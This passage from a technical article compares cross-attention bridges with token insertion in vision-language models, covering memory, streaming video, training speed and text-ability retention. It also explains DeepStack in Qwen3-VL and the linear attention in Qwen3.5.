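| Cross-attention, with FFN updates to the image | 57.8 | 1,504 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Token insertion | 62.8 | 1,501 | 1.2 | 29.5 |

The third row shows that passing the image through the FFNs accounts for 24.9 of the 29.9 units of extra training memory but barely affects streaming. Token insertion is resource-intensive in streaming because every earlier frame stays in the cache, so the gap widens as a video goes on. The figures in the table describe only one test set-up.

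The live captioning system that Böhle and colleagues built takes in two frames per second. A model that can process 6.8 frames per second keeps up, while one that can process only 1.2 falls further behind with every frame. The bridge's memory use stays nearly constant because each new frame replaces the last and only the text accumulates. In one sample, the captions appeared 0.08 seconds after each frame, and the delay did not grow. Compressing each frame with a Q-Former before insertion makes memory use grow more slowly, but a long enough video still exhausts the available memory.

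Most of this advantage comes from dropping old frames. On the project page, Böhle and colleagues compare their design to aggressive cache clearing, and some token-insertion systems also delete old frames. mPLUG-Owl3 uses cross-attention but keeps all its images, so its image memory grows. Dropping old frames lowers accuracy moderately. When a converted Qwen2.5-VL-3B could attend directly only to the latest frame, it averaged 3.9% below the original on video tests. Giving it access to all the frames at once raised all six of its scores by 1.0 to 4.3 points.

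Cross-attention did not save time in Kyutai's full training runs of the 2B model. On 64 GPUs, training took 25 hours with cross-attention and 24 hours with token insertion.

NVIDIA's models gained more, because they are larger and trained with up to 1,792 visual tokens per image. On 128 GPUs, Dai and colleagues trained the 34B bridge at 50.6 examples per second, the hybrid at 36.2 and the token-insertion model at 28.8. The bridge's sequences were only 36% as long as the token-insertion model's, but it trained only 1.8 times as fast, because it runs ten extra layers and the 6-billion-parameter image encoder does the same work in all three models.

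### Why developers accept the cost

Models that insert tokens read documents and charts better in matched comparisons, which matters for many commercial uses. They are also easier to build, because a developer needs a projector and some data, and the language model keeps its architecture. The projector can be large, with about 620 million weights in NVIDIA's 72B model, but ten Flamingo-style layers of the same width would have about 8 billion.

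Dai and colleagues say that a bridge complicates a model because it needs extra modules, masks that match each piece of text with the right image, and much more training data before it works well. They add that token insertion makes it easier to extend a model to also generate images or sound.

Token insertion also works well with existing software. Programs that run language models treat a visual token in the cache like any other token, so methods developed for long texts also work for images. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says that Alibaba's Qwen team runs its models with vLLM or SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models. One of vLLM's main features is efficient management of the KV cache, which is what token insertion needs most. A bridge, by contrast, needs separate storage for image features and its own rules for when to replace them.

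These reasons are convincing for a general-purpose assistant that receives a few images per conversation, but weaker for live video, where the inserted tokens may use up the available memory.

### Does a bridge protect the language model's text ability?

If a developer freezes the language model and adds a bridge, software can switch the bridge off for prompts without images, and the model then gives exactly the same answers as before. Dai and colleagues therefore list no change in text scores for Meta's 70B and 405B models with vision. But token-insertion models, whose developers usually train the language model too, have often become worse at text tasks. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the average score fell from 54.8 to 47.9 for VILA-1.5 40B and from 76.6 to 69.9 for an InternVL 2 model with 76 billion parameters.

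However, the protection comes from freezing, not from cross-attention. Yue and colleagues trained several designs from Qwen2-7B-Instruct on the same data and tested them on three text benchmarks.

| Design | Text average | Image average | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 61.1 | – | – |
| Flamingo-style cross-attention | 56.0 | 64.5 | 9.8 |
| mPLUG-Owl3's attention | 56.2 | 64.7 | 8.7 |
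| Token insertion | 57.4 | 65.9 | 22.0 |
| LaVi | 59.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 |

LaVi, their own design, uses the image to adjust the normalisation step inside some of the language model's layers. The bridge reduced text ability slightly more than token insertion did. A frozen language model with the bridge switched off would have kept its score of 61.1, so either training changed the language model or the added layers stayed active on text questions.

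Developers can also preserve text ability by training on good text, as NVIDIA did. Most of the gain in its models' average text scores came from mathematics. The token-insertion model rose from 59.7 to 73.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but fell from 82.3 to 82.0 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The extra mathematics in the training data improved the model's mathematical ability, so the average overstates how well the model kept its older abilities. Still, a loss of 0.3 points is little reason to choose a different architecture.

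Qwen3-VL provides similar evidence. Its developers trained every part of the model on about two trillion tokens of mixed data, which included text-only examples throughout. They report that the largest version beats its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks. The vision model also had more training, so the comparison isn't controlled.

Freezing the language model also weakens performance, mostly at reading text in images. NVIDIA's 72B bridge with a frozen language model did only about as well as its 34B bridge with a trained one, scoring slightly higher on MathVista but lower on documents. Freezing makes the most sense for a developer who must guarantee that answers to text-only prompts don't change, or who lacks good text data. For others, preserving text ability is probably a weak reason to choose a bridge with a frozen language model.

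### DeepStack and the current open models

Developers of closed models mostly don't disclose how they connect images to text, so claims about what most models use apply only to open ones. Meta was the most prominent developer of open models to use a bridge, and it switched to inserted tokens with Llama 4 in 2025. Qwen3-VL also inserts tokens, using a SigLIP 2 encoder and a two-layer projector that merges each 2 by 2 block of patches. NVIDIA's Cosmos3 models descend from Qwen3-VL and keep its design.

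Qwen3-VL also has DeepStack, the addition that Lei and colleagues turned off in their tests. It works as follows:

1. The last encoder layer supplies the ordinary visual tokens, which enter the sequence as in LLaVA.
2. Software also takes features from three earlier levels of the encoder.
3. A separate projector for each level converts its features to the language model's width.
4. The software adds the results to the hidden states of the visual tokens after each of the first three language-model layers.

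For the visual token at position $i$ and layer $l=1,2,3$, the last step is

$$h_i^{(l)} \leftarrow h_i^{(l)} + P_l\big(z_i^{(l)}\big)$$

where $z_i^{(l)}$ holds the features from one encoder level and $P_l$ is the projector for that level. *ReLoop-UME* (2026) instead places these additions at layers 5, 11 and 17 of the 2B language model. Those are more likely the encoder layers that the features come from, since the Qwen team specifies the first three language-model layers.

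DeepStack is still token insertion, because the visual tokens occupy places in the sequence and pass through every layer. Like key-value injection, it supplies fresh encoder features after the first layer, and this doesn't lengthen the sequence or enlarge the KV cache. The original DeepStack, from 2024, used this to process images at higher resolution. Its 7B version puts 576 tokens from an overview into the sequence, then adds four more groups of 576, from a sharper version of the image, at the same positions in later layers. Inserting all 2,880 as separate tokens would take about 1.5 GB of cache instead of 302 MB.

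*Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) tested what the added features do. The researchers changed an object in a photograph from red to blue, supplied the edited picture through either the added features or the ordinary tokens, and asked for the object's colour. In the original DeepStack, 63% of answers changed when only the added features came from the edited picture, and 5% when only the ordinary tokens did. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, the ordinary tokens changed 65% to 74% of answers and the added features changed none. IBM's Granite Vision 4.1, which has seven sets of added features, relied slightly more on them than on its ordinary tokens.

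Removing the added features from Qwen3-VL-8B lowered its score on GQA questions about object properties by only 0.3 points, so the features may serve mainly as a backup. When Du and colleagues blurred striped shapes for both routes, the 8B and 32B models each lost 50 points of accuracy at naming the stripes' direction. Restoring sharp features through the added route alone recovered 48 of those points in the 32B model but only 8 in the 8B model. On short text and DocVQA, it recovered little in either model. These tests change a finished model, so they don't measure how well Qwen3-VL would perform if Alibaba had trained it without DeepStack. *ReLoop-UME* lists DeepStack for Qwen3-VL but not for its successor, Qwen3.5, so Alibaba may have dropped it.

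Inserted tokens also take much less memory in Qwen3.5. According to *ReLoop-UME*, only six of the 24 layers in the 2B version use ordinary attention. The others use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary instead of keys and values for every token. Based on the listed sizes, each token adds about 12 KiB to the cache, compared with 112 KiB in Qwen3-VL-2B and 512 KiB in the 7B LLaVA-1.5. At their full context of 256K tokens, the cache would take about 3.2 GB in Qwen3.5-2B and 30 GB in Qwen3-VL-2B.
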